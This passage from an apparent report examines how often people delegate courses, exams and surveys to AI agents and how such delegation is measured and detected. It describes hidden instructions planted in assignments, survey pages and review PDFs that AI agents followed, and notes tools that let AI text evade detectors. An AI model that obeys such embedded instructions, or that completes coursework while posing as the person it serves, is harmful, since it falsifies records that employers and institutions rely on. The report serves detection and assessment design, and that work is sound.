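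The test needs to be repeated because results go out of date quickly. All the major AI companies released new models after the *Penny for Your Prompts* researchers collected their survey responses and before they finished analysing them. Using the same instruction and the same copy of the course each time lets the tester see whether the agent has changed. A new version may do worse, for instance because its maker has trained it to refuse coursework.

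A buyer of training can also ask the vendor for this record. A vendor that is confident agents can't finish its courses should be able to say which agents it tried, when, and what happened in each run.

### Interpreting failures and successes

What a failed test shows depends on why the agent failed. An agent that refuses may be able to do the course, and a different agent or a differently worded request might succeed. An agent that gets stuck on a menu has a technical problem that the next release may fix. Of these failures, only failing the quiz after working through the material suggests that the questions were too hard, and this is likely to be the least common failure with current models.

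Ten failures in a row also don't prove that an agent can't complete the task. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten independent runs about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees ten failures can't confidently rule out a success rate of one in four. By the same standard, the rate could be as high as 45% after five failures. An employee whose agent succeeds one time in four has a 76% chance of at least one pass in five tries, if the platform lets her start again.

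Gemini refused in all 90 runs, which is much stronger evidence, but only about Gemini in February 2026. Perplexity's agent, given the same plain instruction, completed the ordinary survey every time. The three agents' average completion rate on that survey was 50%, but someone who wanted to delegate it would soon find the agent that worked. An organisation should therefore judge its exposure by the best result rather than the average.

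One unaided pass by an agent shows that delegation is possible, and further runs show how reliable it is. For an exam, the share of runs that the agent passes estimates a, its pass rate in the earlier calculation of what a pass is worth. If the agent passes the aircraft course in 90% of runs, the manufacturer can use 90% for a instead of guessing, but it will still have to guess d, the share of incompetent workers who delegate.

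### Whether people actually do it

Second Breakfast's *Secret Agent Man*, a newsletter issue published when Einstein appeared, calls the tool a scam. It argues that agents mostly can't do what Einstein's website promised, and certainly can't do it consistently, because no two instructors set up a course in the same way. It also argues that even 20 demonstrations would not amount to a revolution in education. Einstein's statistics course shows that the claim about ability was too strong. The claim about consistency holds up better, since Claude finished the same survey only half the time. The newsletter is also right about demonstrations, because people whose agent finishes a course are more likely to post a video than people whose agent gets stuck, and the videos don't show how many students delegate.

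Survey researchers have had a similar dispute. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link from one that joins a survey panel by itself, builds a history there and goes undetected. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the first, and object that Westwood withheld the code needed to check the result. One author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is good, but it should not reassure an employer or a university, because an employee already has a genuine account with a genuine history and only has to give the agent a link.

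Studies have often found far less agent use in surveys than agents' abilities would allow. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. The study found that fewer than 1% of these responses contained text a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of those from a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

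Zhang and colleagues also found low rates on Prolific, where 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five effective checks, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person and 41% of respondents on Mechanical Turk. Respondents on both platforms had access to the same commercial agents, so the difference between them must come mostly from who signs up, how the platform screens them and what they stand to gain.

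One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study, built by someone who knew the checks in advance, passed all four that it faced. It cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1, so nobody would use it to make money. People taking a licensing course would use an agent to save time instead, and $6 would be a small price for skipping a day of coursework.

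## Estimating how many people delegate

There seems to be no good published estimate of how many people have AI agents do tasks meant to certify their own competence or attention. Agents that can finish a whole course have been easy to get only since the middle of 2025, and people who use them have a reason not to mention it. The best-studied precedent is contract cheating, in which students pay someone to do their work. In decades of surveys, the share of students who say they have ever done this ranges from about 2% to almost 16%. Some of that variation probably comes from how the researchers asked.

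### Paying someone to do the work

Across 71 survey samples going back to 1978, covering 54,514 students, an average of 3.52% admitted to paying someone else to do an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the average was 15.7%. The increase may have occurred because students became more willing to admit cheating of every kind, or because cheating in general grew. Most of the surveys relied on whoever chose to answer, often with a low response rate and no guarantee of anonymity. A student who has bought an essay has little reason to volunteer for such a survey, so the true rates were probably higher.

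Ordinary surveys in Australia suggested that about 2% of students bought work at some point in their studies. In *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, Curtis, McNeill and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,098 students at 12 Australian institutions and compared normal survey instructions with a method that rewards truthful answers. With the reward, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting ghostwritten work. After a further adjustment, they estimated that 7.9% of students buy and submit assignments, and that 11.4% get pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites.

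The method, called Bayesian Truth Serum, is designed to reward honesty even though no one can check the answers. Each student answers the question and predicts what share of the others will say yes. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. If 6% say yes but students predicted 3% on average, "yes" scores ln(6/3), or 0.69, and "no" scores ln(94/97), or −0.03. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

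Honest answers score higher under this rule because people treat their own behaviour as evidence about others. A student who has bought an essay will usually think that buying is more common than her classmates think it is, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the class predicts. A student who has never bought one expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Few students will work this out themselves. Researchers who use the method generally tell people that truthful answers score better, and the method may work mostly because people believe them.

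If the 7.9% estimate is right, ordinary Australian surveys found only about a quarter of the students who bought work. Multiplying every survey estimate of AI use by four would be risky, though, because people may be less ashamed of using an agent than of paying a ghostwriter.

Figures like these also count people, whereas the base rate is the share of all submissions that were in fact delegated. If 8% of students each buy two of their 40 assignments, only 0.4% of submissions are bought. Agents probably bring the two numbers closer together, because a second bought essay costs as much as the first, while someone who has set up an agent for one course can use it for the next at almost no extra cost.

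Online exams are a closer match for most workplace training, because people take them alone at a computer. Newton and Essex (2023), in *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase*, pooled 25 samples with 4,672 students, of whom 44.7% admitted to cheating in an online exam. The rate was 29.9% before COVID and 54.7% during it. These samples were also weak, because at least 23 of the 25 consisted of students who chose to respond, and only two studies reported the size of the population they sampled. "Cheating" covered everything from looking at notes to having someone else sit the exam. The most common reason students gave was that they had the opportunity. This is worrying for any employer that uses an unsupervised quiz, because an agent gives everyone that opportunity.

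### AI help and full delegation

Surveys about AI produce much larger numbers, mostly because their questions are much broader. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites two surveys of UK students, in which 88% had used AI for assessed work in 2025 and 94% in 2026. Such use ranges from asking for an explanation of a theorem to handing over the whole assignment, so an organisation that took 94% as its rate of delegation would greatly overestimate it.

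Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower rates. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Paustian and Slinger in which 39% of students admitted to using AI to answer exam or quiz questions, but only 7% had used it to write entire assignments. The largest survey of undergraduates so far, published in *Science* in May 2026, covered more than 95,000 students at 20 US research universities. About two-thirds of them used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, or roughly 6% of all respondents. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, who led the survey, told Kapoor in an interview that it is unclear whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

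Chirikov gives two reasons why the 9% is conservative. The survey dates from spring 2024, which he describes as "a past life already". The questions were indirect to make honesty easier, but students still had to recognise that they had broken the rules, which differed between courses.

| What the figure counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI for assessed work | UK students, 2026 | 94% |
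| AI answered exam or quiz questions | Students, 2024 | 39% |
| AI wrote an entire assignment | Students, 2024 | 7% |
| Cheated with AI, by the student's own judgement | AI users at 20 US universities, 2024 | At least 9% |

None of these figures measures how many people had an agent log in and complete a task. The 7% figure comes closest, but it is from 2024, before such agents were easy to get.

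Some students who cheat with AI would otherwise have cheated another way, such as by copying a friend's homework, so they don't add to the number of cheaters. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six US high schools about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI had not changed the schools' patterns of cheating. This kind of substitution may be less common in compulsory workplace training, because employees have usually had no one willing to take the course for them.

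### A course at Brown

Comparing the same people's results with and without supervision doesn't require asking them anything. The best-known recent example is an economics course that Roberto Serrano taught at Brown University in spring 2026. A gunman had killed two students on campus the previous December, and two of the wounded were in Serrano's class. To spare students the stress of a classroom exam, he gave a take-home midterm for the first time in his 34 years at Brown. The exam was closed-book, and he made it harder than usual because students would have plenty of time.

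All 86 students took the midterm on 5 March. According to *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026), the mean was 96 and 40 students scored 100, whereas past averages ranged from 65 to 80. One question had a short, direct proof, but dozens of students gave the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced when the graders gave it the question. *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams*, in the Brown Daily Herald, adds that students who often studied together handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions. At least some of the cheating may therefore have been ordinary collaboration.

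Serrano told the class what he had found and moved the final into a supervised room. He said only the final would count if its grades didn't resemble the midterm's. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that eighteen students then withdrew and nine more did not turn up. Of those 27 students, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. The remaining 59 averaged 48.6, the lowest result in the history of the course, and 19 of them failed. The best student got 95 on both exams. Serrano voided the midterm.

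This is strong evidence that many students cheated, but we can't tell how many from the 47-point fall. The two exams had different questions, and the final lasted three hours while the midterm allowed almost unlimited time, so honest students would have scored lower on the final too. The class was also unusually large. *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026) reports that Serrano had never had more than 30 students in the course. According to *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026), he now wonders whether the promise of take-home exams drew the extra students. If so, some of them may have been weaker students who would have done badly on any supervised exam. Others may have learned less because they expected to take the final at home.

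The students who left might have lowered the average had they stayed. Their perfect scores make their departure suspicious, but withdrawing is also a reasonable response to learning that a course that looked easy will now end in a hard exam.

A rough estimate from the midterm alone depends heavily on what honest students would have scored. Suppose everyone who cheated got 100 and everyone else averaged 72.5, the middle of the old range. For the class mean to be 96, 85% of students would have had to cheat. If the extra time would have raised the honest average to 90, the estimate drops to 60%, or about 52 students. Pascual says that at least 50 cheated, which fits the lower figure. Neither figure distinguishes students who had ChatGPT do the entire exam from those who used it for one proof or worked with friends.

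### Comparing homework with exams on a larger scale

Two studies with much more data compare unsupervised work with supervised exams. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. Pupils reported when they had started using AI, and their teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps first. The researchers compared changes in each group of new users with changes over the same months in pupils who never used AI.

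Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18% respectively, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

The study also uses completion times to estimate how many pupils were outsourcing their homework. Pupils who didn't use AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, according to a summary by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Many AI users finished faster and had high homework scores but low exam scores. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes but only 50% in under 45, so the estimate depends heavily on the cutoff. Completion times also can't distinguish pupils who copied from a chatbot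 from those who copied from a classmate.

AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. This supports the distinction between help and delegation, since only the AI users who hurried their homework saw their scores fall much. The researchers don't claim that the time itself made the difference. The fall in exam scores is surprisingly large for a saving of two or three hours a week, and they suggest that pupils outsourced weekday work too and paid less attention in class. The pupils who took up AI may already have been losing interest in school. Users' and non-users' scores had moved almost in parallel beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

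Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. The earlier calculation of what a pass is worth showed that such a reversal was possible if agents outperform competent people, and something like it happened with these pupils. The strongest pupils also lost the most, 24% against 16% for the weakest third. These results give organisations reason not to assume that only their less able people delegate.

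Chirikov analysed more than 500,000 grades from 2018 to 2025 at a large research university in Texas. He compared courses whose graded tasks AI can do easily, such as writing and coding, with courses where it can do less. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades in the first group rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30% of its 2022 level. The increase was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which suggests that AI was doing the work rather than helping students learn.

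The 13-point rise doesn't measure how many students delegated either. It equals 30% of the old level, so about 43% of grades were already As. Students who would have earned an A anyway could have delegated everything without changing the figure, and others may have reached an A with permitted help. In Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), Chirikov cautions that rising grades don't prove something is wrong and that flat grades don't prove an assessment is valid.

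### Splitting a test at random

An employer can make a cleaner comparison than any of these by randomly choosing which workers take the same test under supervision. For example, the aircraft manufacturer could supervise 500 of its 1,000 workers and have the other 500 take the test alone. It should announce the groups only shortly before the test, because workers who expect supervision may study harder.

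In the symbols of the earlier model, and if agents and competent workers pass equally often, the gap between the two groups' pass rates is:

**unsupervised pass rate − supervised pass rate = (1 − c)d(a − q)**

Dividing the gap by a − q, the agents' pass rate minus that of unaided incompetent workers, gives (1 − c)d, the share of all workers who are incompetent and delegated. The manufacturer can measure a by running agents through the course and estimate q from supervised attempts by new hires who haven't learned the material. With the earlier figures, 87.5% pass unsupervised and 80% pass under supervision. Dividing the 7.5-point gap by 0.75 gives 10%, the share of the workforce who delegated a test they would probably have failed.

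With 500 workers in each group, the gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the 10% could be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Nerves might also lower scores in the supervised room, which would make delegation look more common than it is. The comparison also can't detect competent workers who delegate, because their results would be the same either way. Missing them matters mainly when the record is meant to show attention or presence rather than competence.

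### Why past rates may be too low

Most evidence on contract cheating dates from when cheating took some deliberate effort. Delegating to software may feel different, and experimental evidence suggests that it changes how honestly people behave.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025) used a game in which people watch die rolls and report the numbers, earning more for higher ones. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them. Among those who gave it explicit rules, such as what to report after a roll of three, about 75% were honest. Among those who only set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

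The machine's rules required people to state the lie explicitly, whereas the profit setting let them benefit from a lie without stating it. "Complete this course for me" is more like the profit setting, because the employee never has to type "pretend to be me" or "claim that I have read the policy", even though the agent will do both. The effect appeared both when people had to use the machine and when they could choose whether to use it.

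The game differs from a mandatory course in ways that could affect how many people delegate. Its stakes were small, no participant lost anything, and letting the machine report was allowed. In a safety course, delegating is itself the misconduct, so an employee can't tell herself that she merely chose a setting. The experiment therefore doesn't justify predicting that 84% of employees will delegate. But together with students' statements that they cheated because they could, it gives good reason to expect more people to delegate to agents than ever did to ghostwriters. An estimate from 2022, or even 2024, is probably too low for a task that an agent can now finish alone.

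### A survey that protects the people who answer

An organisation that wants to estimate how many of its own people delegate needs to ask them in a way that doesn't expose anyone. Counts of detected cases, such as KPMG's for its internal training, depend on how hard the organisation looked, and markers miss much of what students outsource. A coin-flip survey is inexpensive and protects people who answer yes, because the coin flip could explain their answer.

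Everyone flips a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes, whatever the truth. Those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody else sees the coin, so a yes proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the total still carries information. If nobody has delegated, about 50% will say yes. If a share x has delegated, the share who say yes is 0.5 + 0.5x, which gives:

**x = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1**

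If 56% say yes, the estimate is that 12% delegated. Someone who said yes then has only a 21% chance of having delegated, since 12 of every 56 people who say yes delegated.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 2 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 400), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 22%. If all 400 answered a direct question truthfully, the margin would be about three points. The coin-flip method needs about 1,500 people to reach a margin of five points.

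Whether the coin method is worth using depends on how many people would lie without it. Suppose 12% have delegated but only half of them would admit it when asked directly. A direct survey would give an estimate of around 6%, however many people took it. With fewer than about 250 people, the coin method's random error is usually larger than that 6-point bias, so a plain anonymous question would be more accurate. With 1,500 people, the coin method is clearly more accurate.

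If people roll a die, say yes on a one and otherwise tell the truth, the margin of error with 400 people is about five points instead of ten. But a person who says yes now has a 45% chance of having delegated, so some people will feel less safe.

The survey can greatly underestimate how many people delegate, because some people who get heads won't say yes to something they didn't do. If one in ten people who get heads says no, the share of yes answers drops from 56% to 51%, and the estimate falls from 12% to 2%. To check for this, the organisation can add a second coin-flip question to which everyone's true answer is no, such as whether they have ever been to the moon. About half should say yes. If only 45% do, some people aren't following the instructions, and the main estimate is too low.

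The question should match what the organisation needs to know. "Have you ever used AI for training?" would repeat the main fault of the student surveys. A better question for the aircraft manufacturer is "The last time your record showed this safety course as complete, did an AI agent or another person do most of it?" The answers give the base rate, meaning the share of current records that are false, rather than the share of people who have ever delegated. A separate question can cover help, such as asking a chatbot to explain a rule.

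The organisation should not collect names, and should promise beforehand not to use the answers against anyone. It should also run the survey on paper, in a meeting, with real coins, because an employee who had an agent take her safety course might well have it fill in an online survey too.

Even a rough estimate can be enough to decide whether to supervise. If supervising a worker costs $50 and 12% of records would be false, supervision is worth paying for only if a false record costs more than about $420 on average. The threshold is about $230 at the top of the survey's range (22%) and $2,500 at the bottom (2%). A manufacturer that expects a false safety record to cost it $10,000 on average should supervise at either rate, so a larger survey is unlikely to change its decision.

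## Detecting individual cases without accusing the innocent

The aircraft manufacturer might learn from a survey that 12% of its course records are false, but not which ones. To find those, it needs a check that it can apply to each record. Any such check can miss delegated work or flag work that a person did themselves. Its sensitivity is the share of delegated work that it flags, and its specificity is the share of people's own work that it leaves unflagged. A check that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity but is useless, so a detection rate means little unless we also know how many innocent people the check flags.

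### Human markers

The best tests of human judgement concern contract cheating. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, paid seven experienced markers to judge the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which had been bought from essay-writing websites. The markers caught the bought papers 62% of the time and correctly recognised 96% of the students' own work. With so few papers and markers, the true detection rate for bought papers could be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

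A larger study from the same team, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), tested 15 markers in four subjects before and after a three-hour workshop. In each test, every marker judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones. At the workshop, the markers debated some of the papers they had misjudged most often and then learned which were bought. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 82%, though practice alone may explain some of the improvement, since every marker attended the workshop. Specificity was 83% before and 87% after, a difference that could be due to chance. This means markers still wrongly suspected 13% of the honest papers after the workshop.

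Markers who aren't looking for cheating find very little of it. The training study describes an earlier experiment in which markers graded 26 bought history papers without suspecting any of them. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly submitted exam scripts written by GPT-4 in five psychology modules at a British university. The markers missed 94% of them and gave them grades that were, on average, half a grade boundary higher than real students' grades. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is several generations old and markers have since had more reason to be suspicious.

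Scarfe's markers caught 6% of the AI-written work and the trained markers caught 82% of the ghostwritten work, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The trained markers knew they were looking for cheating, had to give a verdict on every paper, and would harm nobody if they were wrong. Scarfe's markers were doing their ordinary job and had to become suspicious without prompting. They probably also suspected fewer honest students. With so many differences between the studies, we can't work out how much of the gap arises because AI writing is harder to recognise than a ghostwriter's.

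Markers can do somewhat better when they compare a paper with the student's earlier work. In *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019), 24 markers judged each paper, then judged it again with a software report making this comparison. Their accuracy at detecting bought work rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false positives. The method assumes that the earlier work was the student's own, so it won't help with a student whose agent has written everything since the first week. It also can't help with a workplace quiz, which contains no writing to compare.

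### How often a flag is right

Suppose a trained marker flags a paper. The chance that the student really did delegate it depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, then by Bayes' rule the share of flags that are right is:

**bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − t))**

Curtis and colleagues estimate that 7.9% of Australian students buy work. If the same share of submissions were bought, 79 of every 1,000 would be, and the trained markers would flag 65 of them. They would also flag 13% of the 921 honest submissions, or about 120. Only 65 of their 185 flags, or 35%, would be right.

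| Base rate | Delegated, of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 3 | 129 | 2% |
| 7.9% | 79 | 65 | 120 | 35% |
| 30% | 300 | 246 | 91 | 73% |
| 50% | 500 | 410 | 65 | 86% |

If 7.9% of students buy work and each buys only two of 40 assignments, as in the earlier example, about 0.4% of assignments are bought and roughly 39 of every 40 flags point at someone innocent. In the training study, 73% of the markers' flags were right after the workshop, but every bundle of 20 papers included six bought ones, a share few real classes would reach.

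At low base rates, raising specificity makes flags more reliable by a much larger margin than raising sensitivity does. If the markers caught every one of the 79 bought papers, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 35% to 40%. If they instead wrongly flagged 1% of honest papers, down from 13%, that share would rise to 88%.

A second opinion raises specificity. If two trained markers judged each paper independently and the university acted only when both flagged it, 77% of its flags would be right, though it would catch only 53 of the 79 bought papers. The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Markers tended to make mistakes on the same papers, which is why the workshop could use the ones that had fooled the most markers. A second marker is therefore likely to make the same mistake as the first.

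When delegation is common, a larger share of flags are correct, but an honest person is no less likely to be flagged. An honest student has a 13% chance of a false flag whether half the submissions in her class are delegated or almost none are, and if she is flagged where delegation is common, people are more likely to disbelieve her.

### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors now wrongly flag human writing much less often than human markers do, at least when each text is entirely human or entirely AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts and 200 written by recent AI models. Neither detector made an error. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since a detector with that rate would clear all 200 human texts about 5% of the time. Even at that rate, if 7.9% of the work were AI-written and the detector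 caught all of it, about 85% of its flags would be correct.

Essays that mix human and AI writing are harder to judge. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test of Turnitin's detector on 81 essays. The detector flagged none of the purely human ones, but it often overstated the AI's share in essays with a little AI text and understated it in essays with a lot. Turnitin's percentage is therefore poor evidence of whether a student got some help or delegated the whole essay.

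Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013–15, before today's language models. The researchers then asked an AI to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When the researchers put AI-written and AI-edited text through a tool designed to evade detectors, at least 96% went unflagged. They conclude that people who use AI for honest editing are at more risk of punishment than people who deliberately evade detection.

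That conclusion depends on the rules. The AI had been told to rewrite the prose, not just correct the grammar, so a flag correctly shows that an AI worked on the text, though it can't show who did the thinking. The student has broken the rules if the course bans all AI help, but if it allows AI editing, the same flag would lead to a false accusation.

The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of essays checked. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the same two detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very low false-positive rates for single essays. The rates rose when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use, and rose again when they measured the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an honest student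 who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

Many researchers worry that detectors are unfair to people writing in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Depending on the detector, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. When native speakers edited the manuscripts, one detector's rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 20% to 27%. The study had no native writers for comparison, but Park and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which detectors flagged non-native writers more often than native ones. One of the study's authors works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

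Differences between fields are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample and only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. The gap might reflect bias against fields that use many long or academic words, since texts with such words scored higher. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so increased use of AI in those fields since then seems at least as likely an explanation.

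A university can measure a detector's false-positive rate by running it on several thousand essays written before ChatGPT, with names removed and permission to share them with the vendor. It should count false positives separately for people writing in a second language and for any other group it is worried about. If the detector flags none of 1,000 essays from a group, the false-positive rate for that group is probably below 0.3%. The university should repeat the test when the vendor updates the detector.

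### Mouse, keyboard and platform logs

Most workplace courses end in a multiple-choice quiz, so there is no text to examine. The remaining evidence is how the quiz-taker, human or agent, operated the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who used specially built web pages to book a flight, shop and post on a forum. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' moved continuously. Some agents pasted whole answers, and others typed with gaps of only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

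A classifier trained on such differences told agents and students apart almost perfectly. On a task missing from its training data, its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80, or to between 0.93 and 0.97 if it could also use details of the browser. Part of the drop comes from confusing one agent with another, which wouldn't harm an innocent person. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tool fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

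*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that older detectors often fail because they sort visitors into humans and simple bots. Three of the four detectors tested mistook 30% to 39% of real agent sessions for human ones, while the fourth caught them all. Once the researchers added a separate category for agents, their models missed none. But the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, while the agents filled in forms and read pages, so the models may partly have learned to tell those tasks apart.

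A check that catches one agent may miss another. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each, with 18 checks built in, for *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Logging paste attempts caught two of the agents every time and the other seven never. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot, caught a different two every time. A hidden instruction on one page caught the other five every time. Together, these three checks would have caught all 360 runs.

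Combining checks also combines their false positives. If each of three checks wrongly flags 2% of people and the errors are independent, almost 6% of honest people will fail at least one. An honest student who drafts her answers in a word processor will also paste them in. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may never move the mouse. Wang and colleagues' sample of 56 undergraduates is too small to show how often their classifier would mistake such people for agents. The security company Akamai found that the people its model wrongly flagged tended to open a page, click one link and leave. An aircraft worker who knows the safety rules by heart may well go through her course in much the same way.

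Survey companies also use such checks. According to Retraction Watch, Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The lead author works for Prolific, and with only 124 people, the true false-positive rate could still be 2.4%. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 2.4% of people tested in person failed its five effective checks, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific. If honest respondents on Prolific fail as often as people do in person, about two in five of those flagged there were innocent.

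Error rates on real learning platforms are much harder to find. In *Field Notes*, a post for Moodle, Goodman (2026) says the platform's standard logs can't reveal agents but an add-on called Agent Detection Lite can. The add-on collects thousands of signals per session, including typing and browser details. The post gives no error rates, so we can't tell what share of the add-on's flags are right. Administrators can still sensibly use the add-on to see which courses agents visit most, because they can do so without accusing anyone.

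Logs can be ambiguous even when an exam is supervised. Akçapınar (2025), in *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams Through Behavior Analytics*, recorded whenever 52 students selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page. About a third did these things suspiciously often, and most of that group scored far above the rest, but nobody confirmed that any of them had cheated. One student selected text constantly but scored only 32, and Akçapınar notes that some students select text as they read.

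In a follow-up study, *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) tried to predict from students' first eight weeks on Moodle who would later behave suspiciously in that exam. The best model had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 83%. It mostly flagged students who had opened fewer pages and submitted less work, as ill or struggling students would also do. Akçapınar recommends using the predictions to offer help, not to discipline anyone.

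### Hidden instructions

Some instructors add a sentence to an assignment that a person won't see but an AI will. In *The Case of an AI Agent*, Marcello (2026) describes doing this in an online media-literacy course. She hid an instruction to start every paragraph with a quotation about integrity. A student who was close to failing, and had already taken part in the graduation ceremony, handed in a final paper that contained the quotation ten times.

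Marcello graded the paper, highlighted every repetition and asked the student to get in touch. Within hours the student said it had been a draft and submitted a new version. This version referred to Marcello's comments and included praise for how it met the professor's expectations. Marcello then looked at the student's quizzes, completion times and page views, and concluded that an agent had been taking the whole course.

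The ten quotations are very strong evidence that an AI wrote the paper. The evidence for an agent is weaker, because a student who pasted the assignment and the comments into a chatbot could have produced both versions. That evidence comes from the page views and completion times, for which Marcello gives no figures. The case still shows the value of investigating further after the first detection, since the hidden sentence alone gave no evidence about the rest of the course.

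The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, used a more rigorous version on reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid text in the PDF instructing any AI to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by accident.

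The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked each one, in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden text. The organisers put the chance of even one false flag at 0.0001. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The organisers didn't have to decide how much AI help was too much, because these reviewers had agreed to use none.

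ICML's method rarely flags innocent reviewers because the organisers designed a signal that people almost never produce by chance. A grader has to rely on features that honest work also has, such as bland prose or a sudden improvement. ICML's method is less good at catching AI-written reviews. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time, but reviewers could remove the resulting phrases, and the method was publicly known early in the review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases.

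Hidden instructions may catch even less on web pages. Rilla and colleagues hid six of them in their survey, and only one worked reliably, on five of the nine agents. The researchers had told the agents to ignore embedded commands, as a careful cheater might. Because criminals use hidden commands to hijack agents, AI companies have good reason to train agents to ignore them. This method will therefore probably become less sensitive.

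Hidden instructions can also mislead people who use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud to someone who can't see it. Rilla and colleagues hid their text by moving it off the screen, shrinking its container or making it nearly white. All three methods leave the words in the page, so a screen reader can still read them. A blind student could hear an instruction like Marcello's, reasonably take it for part of the assignment and follow it ten times, and the check would then flag her.

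Rilla and colleagues' survey also contained an invisible checkbox labelled "Please confirm that you have read this." A screen reader might well read the label aloud, and a conscientious person who heard it would tick the box. Hiding such traps from screen readers could prevent this mistake, but it might also hide them from agents that read the page similarly. An instructor who uses hidden text should give students who use assistive software a copy without it, and should ask any flagged student how she read the assignment before drawing a conclusion.

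Visual tests have a similar problem. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers could read a value hidden in a moving image, taking about 11 seconds on average, but a blind person would fail the test.

### Talking to the person

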